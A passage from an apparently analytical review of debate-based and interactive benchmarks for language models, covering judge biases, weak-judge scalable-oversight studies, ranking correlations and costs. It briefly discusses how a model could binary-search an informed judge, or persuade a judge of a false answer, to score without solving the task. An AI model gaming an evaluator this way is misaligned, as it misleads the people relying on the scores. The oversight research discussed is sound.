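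The rating gaps in the *LLM Debate Benchmark* are much smaller, though the conditions differ. A chess player that may write only its move can't reason in writing, while a debater without extended reasoning can still do so in its speeches. The chess experiments also used models from 2025 or earlier, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well current models play.

A game with a fixed rule for winning can still test more than strategy. Some models in *ChessArena* often wrote their moves in a form that the program couldn't read, so a model may lose because it doesn't follow instructions. One of the models on FlagEval-Debate made a similar mistake when it wrote both sides' speeches.

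In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) built 474 puzzle games, each with five levels of difficulty. A program hides something, such as a sequence or a network, and the model asks questions about it until ready to submit an answer. The program replies to the questions and checks the answer by rule, so no judge model is involved.

| Model | Games solved | Average turns in solved games |
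|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 6.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | 73.6% | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5% | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.1% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 10.1 |

Each percentage has a standard error of only about two points, even if we count all five levels of a game as one observation. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 is therefore much too large to be due to chance, though a reply in the wrong format counts as a failure here too. The difference comes partly from how the games were selected, because the researchers removed those that models almost always solved or almost always failed in a preliminary trial.

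Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.5 solved nearly the same share of games, but Claude 4.5 took almost twice as many turns on average in the games it solved. The two models may have solved different games, so the comparison isn't exact, but Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have chosen more informative questions. Advocates of debate hope to find this kind of difference between models with equal scores, and here a multi-turn test showed it without an opponent or a judge.

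The games also tested one part of staying consistent. In some versions, the program gave a false reply to the model's second question and corrected it on the next turn. A good player would drop the conclusions that depended on the false reply and keep the rest. Fan and colleagues report that these corrections lowered success much more than irrelevant text or a change of setting did. Similarly, a debater whose opponent disproves one of its claims has to work out which of its other arguments still hold.

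But these puzzles don't test how well a model anticipates an opponent, because the hidden program has no strategy for misleading players or exploiting their weak points. Games between several players come closer. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced that Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle were adding poker and Werewolf to a platform where models already played chess. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves. The villagers discuss whom to suspect, vote to remove someone, and win if they eliminate every werewolf.

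In Werewolf, the rules determine who wins, but players win by persuading one another. A convincing liar can beat a player who has correctly worked out who the werewolves are. Replacing the judge with a rule therefore removes disputes about who won, but it doesn't separate strategy from persuasiveness.

A debate could use a fixed rule for part of its score. Before the debate about buses, for instance, each side could privately list the three claims that its case most depends on. A side would score a point whenever its opponent withdrew a listed claim. This would reward B for attacking the claim about costs instead of a minor detail. It would also reward A for never admitting a mistake, so the designers would need a penalty for defending a claim after the other side had disproved it. Someone would have to decide when a claim had been disproved.

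## Whether the judge creates the differences it reports

A debate produces a transcript, and the difference between two models appears only when a judge gives a verdict on it. A judge with consistent preferences of its own can put one of two equal models ahead every time, and a judge that can't follow the argument can call two very different models equal.

### How a preference creates or hides a gap

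Arena's rating formula gives a rough idea of what each kind of fault does. In this invented case, models A and B debate many times, and each speaks first in half of the debates. The judge's preference works like extra rating points for whichever model it favours:

| Judge | Real gap between A and B | A wins when speaking first | A wins when speaking second | Average | Gap the average implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
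| No preference | 100 | 64% | 64% | 64% | 100 |
| Adds 100 points for A's longer answers | 0 | 64% | 64% | 64% | 100 |
| Adds 400 points for speaking first | 100 | 95% | 15% | 55% | 34 |

The judge that prefers A's longer answers produces exactly the same result as an unbiased judge would if A were better. A preference for the first speaker favours neither model if they take turns speaking first, but it still makes the measured gap between them two-thirds smaller than the real one, because the first speaker wins most debates.

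Model judges have such preferences. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, told two models to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the debates. Ratings rose with length. Some of the rise may have been deserved, since longer arguments can hold more evidence, but the researchers report that judges favoured long arguments even when they were worse. They also had judges read each debate twice, swapping the order of the two sides. Some verdicts flipped, most often when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident.

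The evidence that judges favour their own model family is more mixed. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign of this in a tournament of 20 debaters. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a related problem, which is that two models ranked higher as judges when they had written the conversations being judged. The study had 21 models read pairs of conversations about the same document, with a flaw planted in one conversation of each pair. To get credit, a judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 came second when it wrote the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order.

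Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but a single model wrote both conversations in each pair, so no judge could favour its own writing over another model's. A more likely explanation is that models find flaws more easily in text like their own. That could still distort a debate, because the judge might follow one side's reasoning better than the other's.

Judges can also lose track of a long exchange. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell clearly after the second round, while GPT-4 Turbo's stayed high for up to six rounds. In RankJudge, weaker judges tended to name evasion as the flaw in an answer, whatever the real flaw was. The weakest judge named it 41.6 percentage points more often than it occurred.

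### Model judges and human raters

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 model judges with people on 631 opening speeches about 76 topics. Expert human debaters had given 152 of the speeches, and six automatic systems had produced the rest. Fifteen experienced raters had scored each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side, and the models received nearly the same instructions.

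Some models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. The stronger models also ranked the sources of the speeches much as people did, but scored them much further apart. Qwen-72B gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. Qwen-72B therefore put the two sources about 2.5 points apart, while people put them a little over half a point apart. Replacing human raters with Qwen-72B would make the same difference in speeches look roughly four times as large.

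Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges are more decisive, and that averaging 15 people smooths out extreme scores. But averaging can't explain much of this gap, because a typical single rater would show the same average gap between two sources as the whole group. The human raters may also have been too generous to GPT-2. There is no known correct score for a speech, so the scores show that models and people use the scale differently, but not which is right.

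Stretching a scale doesn't change which of two scores is higher, so it matters less when a judge only names a winner than when a system averages scores or treats close scores as a tie.

In the same paper, five of the best judges, including models from Anthropic and Meta, all rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. This agreement may simply reflect a shared preference for tidy text, because the human speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1's had paragraphs, three arguments and a summary. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches. The study also covers only opening speeches, and judging a rebuttal may be harder.

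### Six judges with the same ranking

Cao and Zhao ran a smaller tournament seven times, each time with a different judge. With four debaters, each judge decided 600 debates, and each debater took part in 300 of them:

| Judge | Wins for Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B | Mistral Large's lead over Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 233 | 192 | 114 | 61 | 172 |
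| GPT-4o | 215 | 191 | 126 | 68 | 147 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 202 | 190 | 127 | 81 | 121 |
| Mistral Large | 209 | 176 | 122 | 93 | 116 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the test questions | 169 | 167 | 147 | 117 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 167 | 162 | 144 | 127 | 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 150 | 151 | 150 | 149 | 1 |

Six of the seven judges ranked the debaters in the same order as the one-shot test. The two Llama judges separated the top two debaters by only five and two wins, so their agreement on the order of those two could be luck.

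The size of the differences depended heavily on the judge. With GPT-4o mini judging, Mistral Large won 78% of its debates and Mistral 7B won 20%. With Llama 3.1 8B judging, they won 56% and 42%. An evaluator who used Llama as the judge would need about 20 times as many debates to distinguish these two models equally well.

A wide spread in a judge's ratings of debaters can reflect real differences or exaggerated ones, and telling which requires a separate check on the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that stronger judges separated debaters more widely and also picked the right answer more often, so the wider spread probably came from better discernment. Cao and Zhao's figures fit this pattern less well. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by ten points on the one-shot test but didn't separate the debaters more widely. Mixtral 8×7B got 38% on that test and Llama 3.1 8B got 50%, yet Mixtral's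 spread was three times Llama's.

Mistral 7B failed as a judge because it didn't write its verdicts in the required form, so the program awarded the debates to the defender by default. Every model defended equally often, so all four finished with about 150 wins. The totals alone would make the four debaters look equally good. Occasional mistakes of the same kind could also have narrowed the differences between debaters' win totals under other judges.

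Four of the judges were also debaters, which allows a rough check for favouritism. Mistral Large awarded itself 209 wins, fewer than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini awarded it. GPT-4o mini awarded itself 192, almost the same as it got from GPT-4o and Mixtral. Cao and Zhao's second experiment, on questions from GPQA, allows no such check because the only judge was Llama 4 Scout, which was also a contestant. It won between 78% and 87% of its debates against each opponent. It may well have been the strongest of the five models, but a second judge would have helped to test that.

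Agreement among the six judges is weaker evidence than six independent confirmations would be. Two judges are versions of the same Llama model, two are GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and two come from Mistral. All six had instructions to choose the more convincing side, and the debaters' prompts set no word limit. If every judge favored long, confident answers and Mistral Large wrote the longest, all six would rank it first regardless of how well it reasoned. Rerunning the tournament with a strict word limit would help rule this out.

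Arnesen, Rein and Michael found even closer agreement in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained a small Llama model to win debates and compared versions from different stages of the training. The versions' win rates under two judges had a Pearson correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for versions trained to persuade a judge without an opponent. Facing an opponent seems to discourage tricks that work on just one judge. However, both judges were OpenAI models, so they may share preferences too.

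### The evidence that debate helps weak judges

Cao and Zhao conclude that weaker judges can reliably assess stronger debaters. They cite Khan and colleagues in support, but that work mainly tested whether such judges can find the right answer.

In one experiment, two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge, which hadn't read the story, saw three rounds of argument totaling at most 900 words, and a program marked which quotations came from the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, which had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a 2023 paper, had introduced this arrangement, called consultancy, as a deliberate worst case.

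| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Guessing would give 50%, so debate helped both human and model judges a great deal. Human judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript. Model judges did worse when debaters could not support their arguments with verified quotations. The judges lacked only the story, and debate may be less helpful to a judge that lacks reasoning ability.

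In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat the single adviser on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the single adviser is an easy baseline to beat, because it is wrong half of the time.

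Rebuttals may contribute very little. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiments, which also used hidden stories, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time when two speakers argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. One-round debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, worked as well as two-round debates. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing a case for each answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that reading arguments for both answers made human participants more accurate when the AI system's own answer was wrong, but not overall.

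In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from programming tasks and visual puzzles. In half of the comparisons, two debaters each chose their own answer, as in most peer debates, and the judge could reject both. In the other half, one model proposed an answer and another criticised it. Debate led to less accurate verdicts than one-sided presentations in 11 of 16 comparisons and more accurate verdicts in only one. The worst results came when both debaters were wrong. In one programming experiment with GPT-5 mini debating and GPT-5 nano judging, the judge got 11% of these cases right after a debate and 62% after two separate presentations. The judge seems to have assumed that one of two confident debaters must be right. Showing the judge only the answers, without any arguments, worked as well or better in nearly every condition.

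Three months later, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had more success with a proposer and a critic, using different models and test questions. The proposer argued for its answer, the critic was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, on a 100-point scale that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight:

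| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what it had read. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

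Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and a program could check the answers in all these tasks. But the result suggests when an opponent's criticism might help the judge of a peer debate. In the bakery example, B's correction helps a judge that would otherwise miss A's error but does the multiplication itself once B points the error out. A better judge wouldn't need B's help, and a more careless one might believe B even if B were wrong.

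Further rounds again made almost no difference. Where the critic helped, continuing the debate after the critic's first statement left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases.

### Finding the true answer and finding the better debater

Khan and colleagues measured judges' accuracy at 76% and 88% in debates between two copies of the same model. Neither copy was the better debater, so these figures aren't evidence that a judge can rank models.

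When the debaters have to defend assigned answers, finding the truth and separating the models can even conflict. Suppose A defends the right answer in half of its debates with B and the wrong answer in the other half. If A wins a share r of the first group and a share w of the second, then:

A's win rate = (r + w)/2

Judge's accuracy = (r + 1 − w)/2

If the judge always finds the truth, r is 1 and w is 0, so A wins half of its debates however much better it is than B. If the judge always picks the better debater, and that is A, r and w are both 1 and the judge finds the truth only half of the time. A's win rate and the judge's accuracy add up to r + 0.5, which can't be more than 1.5. So if a judge is right in 88% of the debates between two models, neither model can win more than 62% of them.

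Cao and Zhao's main tournament was near the other extreme. DeepSeek V3 beat the original Llama 3.1 8B in 88% of debates as defender and 78% as challenger, so the judge, GPT-4o, sided with the official answer in (88 + 22)/2 = 55% of their debates, although it had answered 72% of the same questions correctly by itself. The judge separated the two models very clearly but did little better than chance at finding the official answer, though Cao and Zhao had not asked it to find that answer.

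Such a judge may be suitable for measuring how well a model argues an assigned side, but it is much less suitable for measuring reasoning, because a model that makes a false answer sound convincing scores as well as one that explains a true answer. The two skills may still be related. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, debaters did better when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive models. However, those debaters could quote from a text, and a program checked their quotes, which makes lying harder.

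The conflict mostly disappears when models choose their own answers, as in Auto-Arena. The model that is right more often should then win more often, so a judge that finds the truth will usually find the better model. When both models are right or both are wrong, the judge needs some other basis for a verdict. The results from GPT-5 nano suggest that a judge may not notice when both are wrong.

### Reducing the judge's influence

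Adding judges helps correct errors that they make independently. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70% of the time, and the unanimous verdicts make the ranking look more reliable than it is.

Combining verdicts has improved judging in some experiments but not in others. Khan and colleagues reduced errors by 19% by taking the majority of three votes from GPT-4 Turbo, but using more than three didn't help. Sternlicht and colleagues got slightly better agreement with human raters by combining three weaker judges, but no improvement by combining the strongest ones. The members of a panel, such as Auto-Arena's committee, should therefore have different weaknesses, and general ability is an unreliable guide to choosing them. In RankJudge, Claude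 Opus 4.7 ranked below Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from a less powerful line, and none of four rewritten prompts raised Opus's accuracy to Sonnet's.

Swapping sides corrects for a judge's preference for one speaking order or one side of a topic, but it can't correct for a preference for length or restore the separation lost in the first table. Researchers could also report how often the swap reverses the verdict, since frequent reversals mean that the judge is responding mostly to order or side. A word limit directly limits the effect of length. Khan and colleagues asked for arguments of about 100 words and discarded those shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

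Showing the judge a reference answer that the debaters can't see makes a fluent wrong answer less likely to win. In Auto-Arena, one of the judges writes this answer, so any mistake in it affects the whole committee. Researchers can instead hide the reference answer from the judge and test how often it chooses the right model when exactly one of the two is right. This takes almost no extra work when an answer key already exists. Tang and colleagues' planted flaws allow a similar test without an answer key, although people who checked 120 of their pairs found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels.

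Automatic checking does the most to prevent differences created by the judge, because the result of running code doesn't depend on its length or style. The check can still be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and ambiguous instructions in 208. After they repaired the benchmark, judges' measured accuracy rose by 20 to 25 points, so many of the judges' apparent errors had been errors in the benchmark.

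A program also can't assess everything in a debate. It could confirm that bakery sales would have to fall by about 9.1%, but not that B's question about this was a good one. A debate system could use the program to score the answers and the judge to score the questions and criticisms, and report the two scores separately. The judge's preferences would then affect only the second score.

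## Whether peer debates agree with other rankings, and at what cost

If exchanges between models bring out a general ability that one-shot tests miss, two systems built on such exchanges should rank the same models in much the same order. Chen and colleagues checked this by running Auto-Arena's debates on the ten models from their LivingArena tournament. They also compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ratings of 10 June 2026:

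| Model | Place in LivingArena | Place in Auto-Arena | Place on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10 | 10 | 10 |

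The squared differences between the LivingArena and Auto-Arena places add up to 168, so the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 168 / (10 × 99) = −0.018

LivingArena's correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.406. With MMLU-Pro it was 0.314, but only six of the ten models had scores on that test.

Chen and colleagues call LivingArena and Auto-Arena "effectively uncorrelated". With ten models, the approximate 95% interval for their correlation runs from −0.65 to 0.63. This rules out close agreement, such as a correlation of 0.9, but not a moderate positive or negative correlation. The intervals for Chatbot Arena (−0.32 to 0.83) and MMLU-Pro (−0.69 to 0.90) are also wide.

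Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the ten models come from only four developers and models from the same developer tend to rise or fall together, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated models would. All three Claude models placed higher in Auto-Arena than in LivingArena, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from second to ninth and Gemini 3.5 Flash from third to eighth. These five models account for 135 of the 168.

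### Different abilities or poor measurement

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what the two systems reward. LivingArena counts valid questions, hits and correct answers, while Auto-Arena has a committee decide which model did better in the whole debate. But LivingArena's credit for writing questions can't be the only reason, because the correlation with Auto-Arena is still 0.18 when models are ranked only by how accurately they answered.

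The other possibility is that at least one of the systems measures poorly. Random noise lowers the correlation between two tests roughly as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each test with a repeat of itself. LivingArena's ranking repeats well. It correlated with that of an ordinary tournament at 0.976 when Chen and colleagues gave every domain equal weight, and at 0.964 when they used the prompt with less strategic advice. They report no second run of Auto-Arena. If the two systems measured the same thing, the true correlation would be 1, and two runs of Auto-Arena would have to correlate at only about 0.4 for noise to lower the observed correlation to 0.63, the top of the interval. If Auto-Arena repeats better than that, noise can't be the whole explanation.

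A repeatable ranking can still be a poor measure of ability, because it may reflect a judge's consistent taste. The best clue comes from splitting Auto-Arena's debates by type of question. Auto-Arena's ranking had a correlation of 0.552 with LivingArena's on questions for which a judge had written a reference answer, and −0.236 on the rest. In Auto-Arena's original design, questions with reference answers cover mathematics, coding and reasoning, while the rest include writing and role-play.

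This split may arise because writing well is a different ability from solving problems, or because judges fall back on their own preferences when they have nothing to check an answer against. Each figure comes from the same ten models, so the difference between them could also be partly luck.

Auto-Arena ranked GPT-5.2 two places above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is hard to explain if Auto-Arena mainly measures reasoning. In LivingArena, GPT-5.2, which ran with reasoning turned off, answered 66.6% of its questions correctly, compared with 97.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

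The judging committee may have contributed to this. Auto-Arena uses five judges and excludes models from either debater's family. In a debate between a Claude and a Gemini model, that leaves only the two OpenAI models, the two DeepSeek models and GLM-5.2, which Chen and colleagues added to have enough judges. If they kept the committee at five, GPT-5.2 judged every such debate, even though it failed a third of its own questions in LivingArena.

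The judges' instructions may also have mattered. In the version Zhao and colleagues published, judges must choose the shorter answer when two models do equally well, although they can also vote for a tie. When two current models debate, both can answer many of Auto-Arena's questions, so a good share of the verdicts under those instructions might depend on brevity.

Other interactive tests also disagree with one-shot rankings. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues obscured parts of programming tasks so that models had to work with a simulated user. Across ten models and three sets of tasks, the models often ranked very differently than they did on the ordinary version. This is evidence that interaction can change a ranking, but not that it always does so in the same direction. Working with a cooperative user who supplies missing details also tests something different from debating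 an opponent who looks for mistakes. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues describe the field of interactive benchmarks as fragmented.

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could run Auto-Arena twice with different committees, using only questions with a known answer. If the two runs agreed with each other but not with LivingArena, that would point to a difference in ability, but if they disagreed, the cause would be unreliable measurement.

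### The limits of human votes

Zhao and colleagues' main evidence was agreement with Chatbot Arena, with correlations of about 0.92. For the ten models of 2026, the correlation between Auto-Arena and Chatbot Arena, calculated from the ranks in the first table, is only 0.32 (approximate interval −0.41 to 0.80).

Auto-Arena needn't have become worse. The 2024 models ranged from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo, whereas on Chatbot Arena only 65 points separated the best of the ten newer models from the worst. By the rating formula, users would prefer the top model to the bottom one just 59% of the time. When the models in a comparison are more alike, the correlation falls even if both tests are as accurate as before. If r is the correlation in a varied group and u is the spread of ratings in a narrower group as a fraction of the original spread, the new correlation is approximately

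r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If r is 0.92 across all the models, r′ is about 0.51 within a group that is a quarter as spread out. A test can therefore agree closely with human votes across strong and weak models but help little in ranking the leading ones, which advocates of debate consider the most urgent task.

But a low correlation with votes isn't necessarily a fault, because votes reward style as well as correctness. Cao and Zhao also point out that voters apply inconsistent criteria. In the first table, users ranked Claude Opus 4.7 second and DeepSeek V4 Flash ninth, but in LivingArena, Opus 4.7 got 84.7% of its questions right and V4 Flash got 97.6%. Most requests from users aren't hard questions with a single answer, so their preference for Opus may be reasonable, but it is a poor guide to which model makes fewer mistakes.

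An invented example shows how misleading the yardstick can be. Give each model a score for correctness and an unrelated score for style, both on the same scale, and suppose that

vote rating = 0.6 × correctness + 0.8 × style

| What the test measures | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 |
| Style only | 0.80 |
| Correctness and style equally | 0.99 |

A perfect test of correctness agrees least with Chatbot Arena's votes. A test that also rewards style agrees with them much more, but is a worse measure of correctness. So if adding debates to a test raises its correlation with Chatbot Arena, that may just be because the judges saw more of each model's style.

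Votes remain useful for predicting which model people will like. To show that debate measures reasoning better than votes do, researchers would need a score that style can't affect, such as the share of new problems each model solves when a program checks the answers.

### Why an orderly ranking isn't proof

Debate results can also be judged by whether they contain cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cao and Zhao found only one cycle, which they call marginal, among their 11 models, and none among the five models they tested on GPQA. They conclude that the debates capture meaningful differences in reasoning.

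The results for the 11 models were at least not random. If coin tosses decided every match, a quarter of the 165 possible groups of three models, or about 41, would on average contain a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Five models provide a much weaker test, because coin tosses would produce a ranking without any cycles 12% of the time.

A consistent ranking doesn't show which trait the debates measure. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer, and models A, B and C write 400, 300 and 200 words on average. If each stays close to its average, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Adding more models would never produce a cycle, because length decides every match. A judge who always preferred the more confident or more polite answer could produce an equally consistent ranking. Near-perfect consistency is evidence that one trait, or a stable mixture of traits, decides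 most debates, but that trait may or may not be reasoning.

It even fits poorly with part of the case for peer debate. If models won by finding each other's weak points, results would depend partly on which models met. A might beat B by catching arithmetic errors, B might beat C on history, and C might beat A by catching contradictions. Such effects could exist without causing cycles if the models differed enough in overall ability, but in Cao and Zhao's tournament they evidently weren't strong enough to change the order much.

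If debates rank models in a consistent order, adding a new model takes fewer debates, whatever trait the order reflects. Cao and Zhao suggest starting with an opponent in the middle of the table, then moving up after a win or down after a loss. With 11 models already ranked, a new model needs at most four matches instead of 11, or 400 debates instead of 1,100 at 100 debates per match. A wrong result is most likely against an opponent of nearly equal strength, in which case the new model usually ends up next to its proper place.

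Cao and Zhao also worry that adding a model shifts the other models' ratings. When they added the Llama model trained on the test questions, DeepSeek V3's Bradley-Terry rating rose from 1963 to 1981, while its TrueSkill rating hardly moved. This was part of why they chose TrueSkill. But every other model's Bradley-Terry rating rose too, by 23 to 28 points. Only differences between ratings matter, so most of this shift doesn't affect how the models compare. The gap between DeepSeek V3 and the original Llama changed from 720 points to 710.

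### What a ranking costs

A debate in Auto-Arena takes nine turns from the debaters and ten verdicts from the judges, so 19 model calls. On average, these calls and the writing of the question use about 71,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 4,300 of output. A one-shot test needs one call per model and, if there is an answer key, no judge. The next table gives the number of calls with 40 questions for each model or pair:

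| Models | One-shot test | Auto-Arena's tournament | Every pair debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 360 | 13,680 | 27,360 |
| 30 | 1,200 | 57,000 | 330,600 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 266,000 | 3,762,000 |

Pairing each model with only a few opponents keeps the growth manageable, but the debates still take dozens of times as many calls as the one-shot test. With 13,680 calls, each of the nine models could instead answer 1,520 one-shot questions. For a model that gets 90% right, that would reduce the standard error of its score from 4.7 points on the 40-question test to 0.8. Debate therefore has to improve on a one-shot test with 1,520 questions to justify its extra calls.

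Zhao and colleagues estimate that Auto-Arena costs $5 per model, compared with $10 for MT-Bench or AlpacaEval and $25 for Arena-Hard. The cost was low because some of the debaters and judges were cheap models. They estimate that a debate with GPT-4o in every role costs $0.22. At that rate, the nine-model tournament would have cost about $158, or nearly $18 per model.

A LivingArena round takes eight calls when the judges accept the question (one to write it, three to check it, one to answer it and three to mark the answer) and four when they reject it. The ten-model tournament took about 26,400 calls, not counting retries. Chen and colleagues later ran 18 models with five judges, which took 12,240 rounds and up to 147,000 calls, more than five times as many calls for less than twice as many models. The two tournaments' rankings correlated at 0.964 on the seven models that appeared in both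 in the same configuration.

Each of Cao and Zhao's 5,500 debates needed at least four speeches and a verdict, for a total of at least 27,500 model calls. Their one-shot test on the same 50 questions needed 550 calls, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the debate ranking.

Cao and Zhao reply that the cost of debate should be compared with the cost of writing new benchmarks. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and more than 60 mathematicians worked on FrontierMath. Computing keeps getting cheaper, while questions that challenge the best models get harder to write. This is a serious argument for reusing old questions. Debate has a similar advantage over human votes, because a new model can be evaluated before thousands of people have tried it. But altering old questions in advance is another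 way to reuse them, and it costs less than debate.

### Interaction and repeated attempts on the same budget

None of these comparisons shows whether a multi-turn exchange is more useful than single answers that use the same amount of computing. Yue and colleagues made such a comparison with 52 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, letting six models work on each problem for up to 20 turns. In a turn, the model could submit a claim, such as that a certain equation was correct, to a judge that had the solution, and the judge would reply "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". The model could also submit a final answer and continue if it was wrong.

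For comparison, each model also tried every problem without interaction, making between one and eight independent attempts, and one correct attempt was enough. Yue and colleagues chose the number of attempts so that the total number of tokens came as close as possible to that of the interactive run:

| Model | Solved with interaction | Attempts on a similar budget |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76.9% | 1 |
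| GPT-5 mini | 73.1% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.1% | 4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 46.2% | 8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34.6% | 2 |

The sixth model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved between 59.6% and 69.2% in tests with different judges. Its budget allowed five attempts. Across the models, results were roughly 20% to 50% lower with repeated attempts than with interaction.

This comparison comes close to the control that Auto-Arena lacks, because the same models answer the same questions with and without an exchange, on similar budgets. Since the budgets are similar, interaction can't be helping only because the model writes more.

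But the judge also gives the model information about the solution, which an opponent in a peer debate usually doesn't have. One sample problem is to find the length of the longest message that fits into a code of 10,000 Roman numerals, and the answer is 5,904 characters. A model that knows only that the answer is below 10,000 could claim that it is above 5,000 and use the judge's replies to keep halving the range. Fourteen replies would be enough, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. If the judge accepted such claims, the model could find the answer within the 20 turns without solving the problem.

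In a conversation that Yue and colleagues published, the model did something similar with a harder problem, which was to count the lists of numbers that no sequence of permitted steps could turn into zeroes. After the judge rejected four of its first five claims, the model proposed that a list could become all zeroes if and only if it contained a zero or a pair of opposite numbers. The judge said yes, and the model gave the right count on the next turn. Finding the rule by testing guesses, without proving it, takes some insight, but nobody in a peer debate could have confirmed the guess with such authority.

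The budgets also leave out the judge's tokens, and the interactive runs allowed more final guesses. Grok had one independent attempt, but in the interactive run it could submit another answer after learning that its first was wrong. In a closer comparison, the model would get repeated attempts and learn after each whether its answer was correct. Replacing the informed judge with an opponent that hasn't seen the solution would then test the kind of help available in a peer debate.

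Yue and colleagues also measured how many problems models solve, but peer debate is supposed to distinguish between models. Interaction could raise every model's score by 20 points without changing the gaps between them. With 52 problems, the standard error of a score near 50% is about seven points, and Grok leads GPT-5 mini by two problems.
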